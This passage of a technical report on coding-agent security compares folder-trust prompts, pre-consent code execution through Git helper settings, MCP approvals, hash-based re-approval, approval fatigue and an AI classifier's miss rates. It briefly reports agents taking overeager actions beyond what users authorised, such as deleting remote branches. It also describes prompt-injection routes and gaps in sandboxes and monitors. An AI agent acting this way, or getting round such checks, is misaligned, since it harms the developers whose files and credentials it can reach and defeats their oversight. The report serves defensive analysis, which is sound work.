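| Zed (November 2026) | Yes | A folder or single file, or a parent folder and everything below | Tools that the user installed for all projects | Yes; the listed restrictions don't cover the agent | Per path and remote connection |

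It is unclear whether Gemini CLI turns on folder trust by default. According to Google's page, it is off, but the security company Adversa AI lists Gemini CLI among four terminal agents that show a folder trust prompt, along with Claude Code, Cursor's terminal version and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The two accounts may describe different versions.

The tools also differ in how much they show the user before asking for trust. Gemini CLI has the most informative dialog. It scans the folder first and lists the MCP servers, custom commands, skills, changed settings and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work) it finds there. It also warns about dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. In the date-parsing example, the developer could see that the project would start a helper program, which is much easier to judge than whether 38 people are trustworthy.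 However, the scan looks for features the tool would load, so it wouldn't flag a hostile sentence in the README.

When Gemini CLI is connected to an editor, it first checks whether the folder is trusted in the editor, and that setting takes priority over its own record. A user who trusted the folder in order to edit some files may therefore have also determined how an agent behaves there.

Accepting a trust prompt approves different things in different tools. Anthropic's security page says that MCP servers in a project's configuration have their own approval prompt in Claude Code. But Adversa AI says that in all four agents it examined, a repository can include approvals for its own MCP servers, which then start as soon as the user trusts the folder. The preselected answer in all four was "yes".

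Codex doesn't let a project change some settings, even after the user trusts it. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* says that project configuration can't change the model provider, the login settings or where usage data goes. A trusted repository therefore can't use these settings to send the developer's requests to a stranger's server. Folder trust could work this way more generally. Accepting the prompt would enable ordinary project settings, but only the user could change the most dangerous ones.

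### Do the prompts control reading?

All these trust features mainly restrict execution and configuration. Depending on the tool, an untrusted folder loses its settings, tasks, hooks or MCP servers. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes nearly the same restrictions for IBM's coding agent, Bob.

The tools differ in whether they let the agent read files in an untrusted folder. VS Code prevents this by turning off the agent, and Cursor's optional restricted mode has much the same effect. Codex and Zed do not load the project's configuration, but none of their listed restrictions stops the agent from reading the files. Zed also starts any MCP servers that the user has installed for all projects, whether or not the user trusts the folder. An agent in an untrusted Zed project could therefore read a stranger's text while it has tools for acting on other services.

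Gemini CLI is a partial exception, because in an untrusted folder it asks before running any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic approval. If that includes the tool for reading files, as Google's wording suggests, the user controls each read. But the user has to approve the read before seeing what the file contains, and can't judge much from the file name about whether the text inside is safe. Claude Code's security page doesn't describe what the agent can do if the user declines to trust a folder, so it's unclear from that page whether Claude Code fits the pattern.

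It is less clear whether trust prompts control instruction files, which the harness loads automatically. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows that Codex adds up to 32,768 bytes of AGENTS.md, or roughly 5,000 words, to its instructions at the start of a session. If the user has marked a project as untrusted, Codex skips the configuration, hooks and rules in the project's .codex folder, but *Config basics* doesn't mention skipping AGENTS.md.

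Gemini CLI may be stricter. In February 2026 a collaborator on the project, galz10 (2026), proposed a new warning stating that GEMINI.md, Gemini's instruction file, has no effect in an untrusted folder. If so, the trust decision controls a file that influences the model's behavior as well as files that start programs. Google's documentation makes the narrower claim that Gemini CLI won't automatically load files from folders named in the project's settings.

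Once the user trusts a folder, the remaining limits on reading mostly protect files outside it. Microsoft's *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code* says that the agent's built-in tools can read only inside the current workspace unless the user grants access to other folders. In Claude Code's Manual mode, where the user approves sensitive actions, the file-reading tool needs approval to read outside the folder where the session began. Claude Code restricts shell commands less. Anthropic lists common commands for displaying and searching files that run without a prompt in every mode, though an optional setting changes this for paths outside the working folders.

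These limits can prevent an agent that is working on the date-parsing library from accessing the developer's tax records, but they don't distinguish between files within the library.

Some of the same tools have stricter controls for text from the web. VS Code first asks the user to trust the website's domain, then shows the fetched content for review before passing it to the model. For most web pages, Claude Code uses a separate model call to read the page and gives the agent that call's answer instead of the raw text. Codex uses a stored index of search results by default, partly to reduce exposure to prompt injection from live pages. These measures all control what the agent reads, and none of the three makers describes an equivalent for repository files.

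The difference is understandable, since the user chose to clone the repository and reviewing every file first would take far too long. But a merged pull request can add a stranger's text to a repository, just as a comment form can add it to a web page. With the trust settings in the table, the date-parsing developer can't have the agent read the folder and also keep the folder's text from influencing which commands run.

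### Read-deny rules and ignore files

Some tools let users list files that the agent may not read. In Cursor, which otherwise allows reading and searching without approval, the list goes in a file called .cursorignore. Claude Code uses deny rules, which name a tool and can also name the files or commands they apply to.

Claude Code also has ask rules, which require a prompt, and allow rules, which remove the need for one. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides the result, so if a rule denies a whole folder, no other rule can make an exception for one file inside it. An instruction in CLAUDE.md may change what the model tries to do, but it can't change what these rules permit.

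Freitag suggests blocking reads in Claude Code to protect sensitive data and to reduce the risk of prompt injection from third-party libraries. When he denied access to a .env file, which often holds passwords and access keys, Claude Code refused to read it and left it out of a list of the folder's contents.

Deny rules work well for secrets, which tend to be in predictable places, but they do much less against prompt injection. The developer with the date-parsing bug could block the copied-in library, and an agent that obeyed the rule would no longer read its comments. This would be worthwhile unless the bug involved that library, in which case the agent couldn't see the code it needed to understand.

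The developer can't block the failing test or the code it checks, either. Text from a blocked file can also reach the agent indirectly, for example if the copied-in library prints an error message during the test. A deny rule matches names and locations, so it works against hostile text only if the developer can guess which files contain it.

Blocking a read completely can be difficult too. VS Code's setting for sensitive files requires approval before the agent edits them but doesn't stop it from reading them. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to using Codex, reported in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration. OpenAI's documentation said users could restrict this. Its documentation from May describes permission profiles for file access, so this may have improved since Duke's tests.

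Claude Code checks its shell command rules against the text of the command, so a deny rule can miss a program it was meant to block if the agent starts that program differently. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that shouldn't depend on how the agent writes a command.

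## Does a trust decision come early enough, and does it hold when the repository changes?

A trust prompt protects the developer only if the tool waits for the answer, and only while the answer still fits what is in the folder. Some coding agents have acted on project files before the developer answered, and several continue to rely on an old answer after other people have changed the files.

### Code that ran before the prompt

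According to Anthropic, the three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user consented all came from the order of events at startup. In one case, a developer who had cloned a repository to review a pull request could trigger a hook in the project's settings just by starting Claude Code. The trust prompt appeared only afterwards, so answering "no" would not have stopped the hook.

In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed something from the folder too early. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the developer accepts the prompt before it reads or runs project configuration. Delaying the reading is sensible because a tool that opens no project configuration before consent is much easier to check than one that opens it and has to work out which parts are harmless. Anthropic advises other makers to treat opening a project like a request arriving from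 the internet, even though it feels local.

According to *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of security flaws, Codex 0.23.0 and earlier loaded a project's configuration as soon as the developer started Codex in the folder. It did this without asking, even when the configuration included commands disguised as MCP servers.

In July 2026 the same kind of fault turned up in a feature of Cursor's command-line agent that protects the developer's own files by giving the agent a separate working copy of the project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a cloned repository could use this feature to run commands before the developer saw the trust prompt. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the developer had turned it on.

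Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found the flaw, and the company reported it on 20 July. Cursor fixed the early start three days later. It then closed the report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact, and published no advisory. Developers with an older version therefore had little reason to update quickly.

### Git's own settings

On 1 September 2026, Manifold published eight more flaws in seven command-line agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) traces them to an old and legitimate feature of Git. Each repository has local settings, and one of them can name a helper program that Git runs to find out which files have changed. Coding agents run Git at startup to get this information and the name of the current branch. If the settings name a hostile program, Git starts it with the developer's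 full access, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the program ran before the developer had accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code, it ran before the developer had logged in, and in Grok Build, it ran at the first keystroke. The model hadn't made any decision by then, so its resistance to prompt injection made no difference.

These flaws also show a gap in the rule Anthropic drew from its earlier reports. A tool can wait for the developer's consent before reading a project's agent settings but meanwhile start another program that reads its own settings. To be safe, the rule has to cover every program the tool starts before the developer consents.

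OpenAI published its own advisories for Codex. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers the helper-program setting, which affected both the command-line tool and the desktop app. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.131.0 of the command-line tool, 26.519.22136 of the macOS app and 26.519.21041 of the Windows app. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) and *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) cover other Git settings that could make the desktop app run a stranger's program. In the latter, OpenAI confirms that the program could run without a trust prompt, command approval or contact with a model.

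OpenAI notes that an ordinary clone doesn't copy the source repository's local settings. The direct form of this attack therefore wouldn't have worked on the date-parsing developer, who cloned the library from GitHub. It could have worked on a colleague who received the same project as a zip file or through a shared drive, and Heaton urges teams to stop using agents on projects that arrive that way.

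Cloning isn't a complete defence, though. The Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Arbitrary code execution via untrusted git repository configuration* concerns Theia, a platform for building code editors, and explains that an attacker can put one repository inside another. A clone then copies the inner repository's settings as if they were ordinary project files.

The makers already knew about most of these flaws. The developer paddo writes in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026) that Microsoft fixed the same class of flaw in VS Code in 2021. The code-analysis company Sonar found it in Claude Code in April 2026. Anthropic fixed it, but it came back in June, and a second way to exploit it still worked on 1 September. Five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates, so other people had probably reported those flaws first.

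Theia's developers chose the broader of two possible fixes. From version 1.70.0, Theia doesn't load its Git extension in an untrusted folder, so no Git command runs there. The user loses some conveniences, such as seeing the branch name, until they trust the folder.

The other way is to keep running Git and switch off each dangerous setting. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes how this failed in DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop program for developers who work with coding agents. The program overrode several dangerous settings whenever it called Git, but it missed one that a comment in its own code listed as a gap. A fixed list of overrides could not have closed that gap, because the repository can choose a different helper for each file. GitLab found that toolmakers tend to disable only the setting involved in their last incident.

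In this case, the hostile program ran when the developer viewed the changes to a file. Careful developers do this before deciding whether to trust a project, so the flaw made the recommended precaution dangerous.

### What does "yes" cover?

Even if a tool waits for the answer, the developer may not know what they are agreeing to. In May 2026, Adversa AI published TrustFall, a comparison of four terminal agents. All four start a project's MCP servers once the developer accepts the prompt, but some prompts make this clearer than others.

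Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* compares the tools' trust prompts. Gemini CLI's prompt lists the MCP servers by name, Cursor's mentions MCP in general terms, and Copilot CLI's doesn't mention it. Claude Code, from version 2.1, asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" An earlier version of that prompt warned that the project could run code through MCP and offered a third choice, to trust the folder with MCP turned off, but Anthropic removed both the warning and the choice.

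Anthropic reviewed the TrustFall report and declined to treat the reported behavior as a flaw. In its view, a developer who accepts the trust prompt consents to everything in the project, including its MCP servers, and so has allowed any code that runs afterwards.

There is a good case for this view, because a developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test is asking it to run the project's code. Zhu and colleagues showed that a hostile test suite can steal data without an MCP server, so blocking the servers and then running the tests would prevent only one kind of attack. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion and advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

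If the developer uses a sandbox, a hostile test can be less dangerous than a hostile MCP server. The agent may run the tests inside the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes the code that runs after the trust prompt as unsandboxed. The MCP server also starts before the developer has asked for anything, so there is no request to check its startup against.

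Anthropic's view also depends on the developer understanding the question. The current wording focuses on who made the project, so someone could honestly answer "yes" without realising that a program is about to start. Adversa AI accepts that trusting a folder may allow code to run and objects only that the prompt gives people too little information. That objection seems right, particularly since Claude Code's older prompt gave them more. An organisation can centrally stop Claude Code from accepting a project's own approvals for its MCP servers, but Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI says his company has seldom seen anyone do so.

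Attackers already exploit these prompts. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, documented by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran tasks from them. The prompt appeared before the tasks ran, but the developers had a reason to accept it because they believed they were preparing for a job interview.

Anthropic made a similar argument in a dispute about approvals for single edits. The security company Wiz found that six coding tools could follow a symlink, a file that points to another file, without checking where it led. According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), a developer using Claude Code could approve an edit to a harmless-looking project file that instead changed a sensitive file outside the project. In Wiz's test, the model had identified the real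 target, but the approval box showed only the project file's name.

Anthropic told Wiz that this was "outside our threat model" because the developer had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. This argument is harder to accept than Anthropic's view of folder trust, because a developer who is asked a vague question about a folder can still investigate, but here the approval box showed the wrong file name. Anthropic also said it had added a warning about links in early February, before Wiz's private report. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their tools.

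Windsurf, another of the six, also had a timing fault. It wrote the change to disk before showing the "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, so choosing "Reject" could only undo an edit already made.

### An old approval for new files

In February 2026, Mindgard reported a different problem to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a developer who opens a project with a harmless configuration in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI and accepts the trust prompt. Later, someone else changes the configuration in an ordinary commit so that a familiar MCP server starts a different program. The developer pulls the commit and opens the agent, which starts the new program without asking.

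This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something once and keeps relying on that check after the thing has changed. Mindgard found nine other attack routes in Claude Code that depended on the same flaw. Even Gemini CLI, which has the clearest first prompt of the three, loaded later changes to a project's MCP servers without asking again.

SSH warns the user when a server's key no longer matches the stored one. A trust check based only on a folder's path can't detect changes in the same way, because the path stays the same after a pull even if every file inside has changed.

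All three makers confirmed the behaviour and closed the reports without a fix. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting what the repository later contains, and that users should rely on normal practices such as code review. OpenAI said that the developer had already trusted the repository and that asking again after changes could tire people out. It added that if several tools asked about the same change, the developer would have to approve it in each one. Google said the behaviour was intended.

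Anthropic's reply is reasonable for a company's private repository if colleagues carefully review every change. It is much weaker for the date-parsing developer, who uses the library but has no say in what its maintainers merge. Mindgard adds that reviewers can easily miss a one-word change to a settings file in a 40-file pull request, especially if they don't know that the word decides which program starts. The original approval also covers changes by contributors who joined later and by anyone who steals a contributor's password or access token.

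Mindgard's strongest argument is that the prompt doesn't specify how long the trust will last. People reasonably assume it covers only the files in front of them. Adding "and anything these or future contributors add later" would make the prompt more accurate, though many developers might still answer without thinking it through.

### Tying approval to content

With content-bound approval, when the developer approves a file, the tool computes and stores a hash, a short value that depends on every character in the file. The tool computes the hash again the next time it needs the file, and the approval lapses if the two values differ.

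Developers already use tools that work this way, such as direnv, which sets up a project's environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) when the developer enters the project's folder. The project supplies a file of setup instructions, and direnv won't run it until the developer approves it. The approval covers the file's location and exact contents, so any edit blocks the file until the developer approves it again. direnv keeps earlier approvals, so the developer can switch back to an approved version without approving it again.

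Jupyter notebooks have a related protection. A saved notebook's results can include web content, such as scripts that would run in the browser when someone opens it. Jupyter signs notebooks with a secret key kept on the user's machine. If another person edits the file, the signature no longer matches, and Jupyter holds back the risky content until the user runs the code again or marks the notebook as trusted.

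A notebook's author can't include a valid signature with the notebook because the key is secret. The agents in the TrustFall comparison lacked this protection, since a repository could include approvals for its own MCP servers. A developer's approvals should be stored where the project can't write to them.

Some coding tools have adopted parts of this design:

- **Codex** has checked hooks this way since version 0.129.0, according to Datadog Security Labs. It hashes the exact definition of each hook, apart from those that an organisation manages centrally, and skips any that the developer hasn't reviewed. MCP servers in a trusted project get no such review and start immediately.
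- **Cursor** used to link its approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so an attacker could keep the name and change the program. The security company Check Point disclosed this in August 2025, and Mindgard says that Cursor released a fix within 13 days.
- **VS Code** asks the user to confirm an MCP server again after its configuration changes, according to Microsoft documentation that Mindgard quotes. Since folder trust already covers the servers in a project's own files, the renewed prompt may apply only to servers configured elsewhere.

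Mindgard proposes a fuller version for all three agents it tested. At approval, the tool would hash the configuration files and any scripts they refer to, then check the hashes at the start of each session. If something had changed, it would show the old and new text and who committed the change, then wait for a decision. If the developer declined, it wouldn't start the affected programs.

A developer would learn more from a prompt like this than from SSH's warning about a changed key, which doesn't include the reason for the change. The tool can show what changed in a settings file, and a developer who sees that a familiar server now starts a different program has a good reason to stop.

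### How often would the tool ask?

Whether approvals tire people out, as OpenAI worries, depends on how often the approved content changes, and that depends on how much of the repository the approval covers. The date-parsing developer pulls 20 times a month, and 2 of those pulls alter the settings file or the instruction file. The table assumes that every pull brings at least one new commit, that the developer starts the agent after each one, and that all ten repositories change at the same rate.

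| Approval covers | Prompts when first opened, per repository | Later prompts a month, one repository | Later prompts a month, ten repositories | Pulls a month with no prompt, one repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The folder's path | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The exact commit | 1 | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| The settings and instruction files | 1 | 2 | 20 | 18 |

Assuming 20 working days in a month, approval by commit would prompt a developer with ten repositories about ten times a day. Each prompt could cover dozens of changed files, and few people would read them all. Approval by settings and instruction files would prompt the same developer about once a day, usually for a short change to one file.

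The real number of prompts could well be lower. Someone who pulls three times between sessions would see at most one prompt for all three. Mindgard argues that the configuration for MCP servers and hooks often stays the same for months, and expects most users to see no prompts in an ordinary week. That is an estimate, but a plausible one for files that only start programs.

Instruction files probably change more often, because maintainers revise them whenever the project's conventions change. Mindgard lists them among the files that can harm a user but does not propose hashing them. If one of the date-parsing library's two monthly changes were an edit to the instruction file, leaving that file unhashed would halve the prompts, but a stranger's edit to it would reach the agent with no warning.

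Including the instruction file adds prompts, and they can be harder to judge. A developer can judge a changed program name in a settings file fairly easily, but when AGENTS.md gains a new paragraph, the hash shows only that the text is new, and the developer still has to decide whether it is safe.

The last column of the table shows what hashing only the settings and instruction files would miss. In the other 18 pulls, the project may have new source code, tests or documentation, which the agent can read and run without new approval. Hashing wouldn't detect an attack that left those two files unchanged, such as data-stealing code that runs with the tests.

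### What a matching hash doesn't cover

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer approved it. If the file was already malicious, the hash will still match, much as SSH keeps trusting an impostor's key that was accepted on the first connection. A program's behaviour can also change while the approved file stays the same, and the file's hash won't detect that.

Codex's hash covers a hook's definition but not the script it names, so an attacker could edit that script in the same repository without triggering a new review. Mindgard proposes following references from one file to the next, but it is hard to know when to stop. Datadog Security Labs got Claude Code to run a program from a trusted repository in place of Git by changing an environment variable in the project's settings. Many other variables can affect which code a program loads, and Datadog concludes that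 a list of the dangerous ones will always be incomplete. Hashing every file would remove the need to decide which files or variables to check, but it amounts to approval by commit, with 20 prompts a month for one repository.

Code can also come from outside the repository. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* reports a test by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla, with a repository that contained nothing a scanner would flag. A setup step was designed to fail, and Claude Code ran the usual fix, which fetched the harmful code from the internet. The attacker controlled that code separately and could change it at any time, so every file in the repository could still have matched its approved hash. A sandbox that blocks unknown network addresses might have stopped this, since it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the files as hostile.

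Remote MCP servers have a similar weakness. Anthropic points out that a developer can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, while the owner of a remote tool can change its behavior any time after approval. The settings file contains only the server's address, so the file's hash stays the same when the tool changes. Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises users to treat any others as untrusted and try them on fake data first.

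A stored hash is also useless if the tool never acts on it. Mindgard found that Codex already computed a fingerprint of each project's configuration but didn't use it to cancel old approvals when the configuration changed. From the outside, a developer can't easily tell whether a tool enforces the hash it records, except by changing a file and seeing whether the tool asks for approval again.

Mindgard suggests checking files at the start of a session, but a developer may pull changes mid-session. If the agent then reloads its settings or restarts an MCP server, it could use content that nobody has approved. The safer rule is to check a file each time the tool loads it, and to use the same copy that was checked.

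The hardest case may be a file that changes on the developer's own machine. Datadog Security Labs mentions three malicious packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that added hooks to Claude Code projects. The hooks ran each time the developer reopened the project. Because the change didn't arrive through a pull, a tool that checked only new commits would have missed it. A tool that hashed the files at startup would have caught it.

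Coding agents also change these files, often for good reasons. Suppose the date-parsing developer tells the agent to remember that the tests need a particular time zone, and the agent adds a line to the instruction file. The hash no longer matches, so the next session would begin with a prompt about a change the developer had requested. The harness could avoid that prompt by automatically approving whatever the agent writes. But if hostile text in the README had led the agent to add a second line, the harness would approve that too, and the agent would load it in every later session. Showing the developer both lines before renewing the approval would add a prompt, but the developer could then notice the line they hadn't asked for.

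## How much protection do people's answers to prompts give?

After the developer has trusted a folder, the harness can still ask for permission before it runs a command or makes an edit. These prompts protect only developers who refuse the harmful requests. Usage data show that people approve nearly every request, but finding out how much harm they let through requires a different kind of measurement.

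### What the usage data show

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Within weeks of the launch, the company saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Anthropic first responded by adding a sandbox, so that many commands could run without a prompt. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Most of the remaining prompts probably concern something outside the sandbox, so they deserve more attention than the average prompt did before. The drop in prompts doesn't show whether people give them that attention.

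People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

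Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but it is a weaker defence against theft, because one command can send a password file away before anyone reacts. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with security. The most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

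### Why an approval rate isn't enough

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of them harmful. One user refuses exactly those 70. Another refuses 70 requests at random, of which about 5 are harmful on average. Both users approve 93% of requests, but the first stops every harmful request and the second stops about 7% of them.

The true share of harmful requests is surely much lower than 7%, which makes the approval rate even less informative. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

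The missing information is easier to see in a formula. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *a* the share of harmful requests that the user refuses, and *b* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. The overall refusal rate is then

*R* = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

Usage data give *R*, but the protection depends on *a*. To measure *a*, someone has to plant known harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse. Measuring *b* in the same sessions would show whether those refusals were any better than chance.

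Anthropic ran the first half of this test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

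Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's ordinary users refuse prompts, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one. But they still approved about six in seven dangerous commands, and in the longest sessions they would have been barely more likely to refuse a dangerous prompt than a harmless one.

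The testers in this study weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk. On the other hand, a real attacker would avoid a clearly dangerous command if a subtler one would work. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to stop asking by default. Even so, the study is much better evidence about the value of prompts than any approval rate.

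### What carries over from phones and browsers

Researchers studied permission requests long before coding agents existed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) summarise that research in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Android users gave permissions limited attention and had a limited understanding of them. How a browser presented a warning affected how people responded, and people gave less attention to warnings they had seen repeatedly.

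People almost certainly also pay less attention to a coding agent's permission prompts as the prompts repeat. Anthropic's testers did so within a single session, and a coding agent can produce dozens of prompts a day.

The finding about comprehension carries over less directly, because Android's permissions were written for the general public, while most people who use coding agents can read a shell command. But reading the command isn't always enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of problems that users reported with agents, gives the example of a prompt to run a project's setup script. The command is short and familiar, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Of the study's 290 reports, 31 involved an uninformative approval prompt, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. Because the study covers only reported problems, these counts don't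 show how common either is in ordinary use.

The browser research on presentation suggests that better prompts could help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while the most informative displays are used for file edits and plans. Just making a request less intrusive is unlikely to work, given that VS Code's test users ignored its quiet notice about restricted mode. Unlike a browser, which usually warns because it has detected something wrong with a site, an agent often prompts only because the action belongs to a category that needs approval. People who take rare warnings seriously may not do the same with routine prompts they see dozens of times a day.

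Developers who review code carefully don't always review prompts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific and didn't aim for a representative sample, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

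### How one answer becomes a rule

Many prompts offer a third choice besides yes and no, which is to allow similar actions from then on. This saves an allow rule, and later actions that match the rule's pattern run without a prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, describe the effect with sets. In slightly simpler notation, let *S* be the set of actions that need no approval to begin with, and let *M*(*r*) be the set of all actions that match a rule *r*. If the user has saved rules *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the set of actions that need no approval is

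*A* = *S* ∪ *M*(*r*₁) ∪ *M*(*r*₂) ∪ … ∪ *M*(*r*ₙ)

Saving one more allow rule *r* changes *A* to *A* ∪ *M*(*r*), which is everything in *A* together with every action that *r* matches, including actions the user has never seen. To make *A* smaller, the user has to delete a rule or add a deny or ask rule.

Suppose the developer of the date-parsing library gets tired of approving each test run and allows all commands that start with `python`. The developer wanted the agent to run the tests, but *M*(*r*) contains every Python program the agent could run, including any it has just written. Python programs can delete files and open network connections, so this one rule allows nearly anything the developer's account can do.

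If the developer instead allows only the project's own test command, *M*(*r*) contains a single command, but other people can change the files that determine what it does. The rule would still match after a pull that added hostile code to the tests. VS Code's documentation says more generally that matching a rule doesn't prove a command's effects are safe.

Broad rules seem to be common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. It's unclear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are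 percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who had created a rule had created a very broad one. Otherwise, about half had. Permission checks were turned off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

The agent's requests also shape the rules that users see, and Yang and colleagues found that text in a repository can influence which rule an agent proposes. A developer should therefore judge a proposed rule by everything it would match, which is harder than judging the command on the screen. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools avoid treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user who keeps approving may just be tired of being asked.

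### Is it still worth asking?

The best argument for prompts is that the developer has information the harness lacks. The developer in the date-parsing example knows that the task is to fix one test and that the library came from a public project with 38 authors. If the agent asks to upload a file, the developer can see that the task doesn't require it. If the agent asks to install an unfamiliar package, the developer may remember that the maintainers adopted it last week. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that people do use this kind of knowledge. Their decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where the agent was running.

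This knowledge helps only when the request looks out of place. The prompt to run the date-parsing tests would look the same after someone added data-stealing code to them, and the developer would have good reason to approve it because running the tests is part of the job. In the flaw that Wiz found in several coding tools, the approval box showed the wrong file name. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't have helped in either case.

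Writing rules in advance doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

Prompts are probably most useful when they are rare, concern actions with serious consequences, and show what the action will do. Developers seem to want limits on agents as well as prompts. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, they asked for agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the responses.

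### Letting a classifier answer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a language-model classifier that decides whether to allow or block an action. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, and that a repository can't turn the mode on through its own settings.

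Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a request goes through up to three checks:

1. Claude Code allows actions on a built-in safe list, such as reading and searching files, and actions that match the user's allow rules. It ignores rules that it recognises as broad enough to run any code.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because the user can review them later in Git.
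3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first one flagged.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the results of those calls, so text in a hostile README can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, so they can't sway the classifier towards approving a bad action. The drawback is that the classifier has less information about what led the agent to an action.

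Anthropic's figure of about 83% comes from a test on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised, for example by deleting remote branches after a vague request to tidy up. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 actions tested, or about nine. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The 83% also doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection, since nobody had planted text to cause these actions.

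Other tests gave very different results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), working independently of Anthropic, wrote 128 requests for maintaining software systems for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Each request had a clear goal, but its permitted scope or level of risk was unclear.

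| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions, and 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after the changes | 7% | Not reported |
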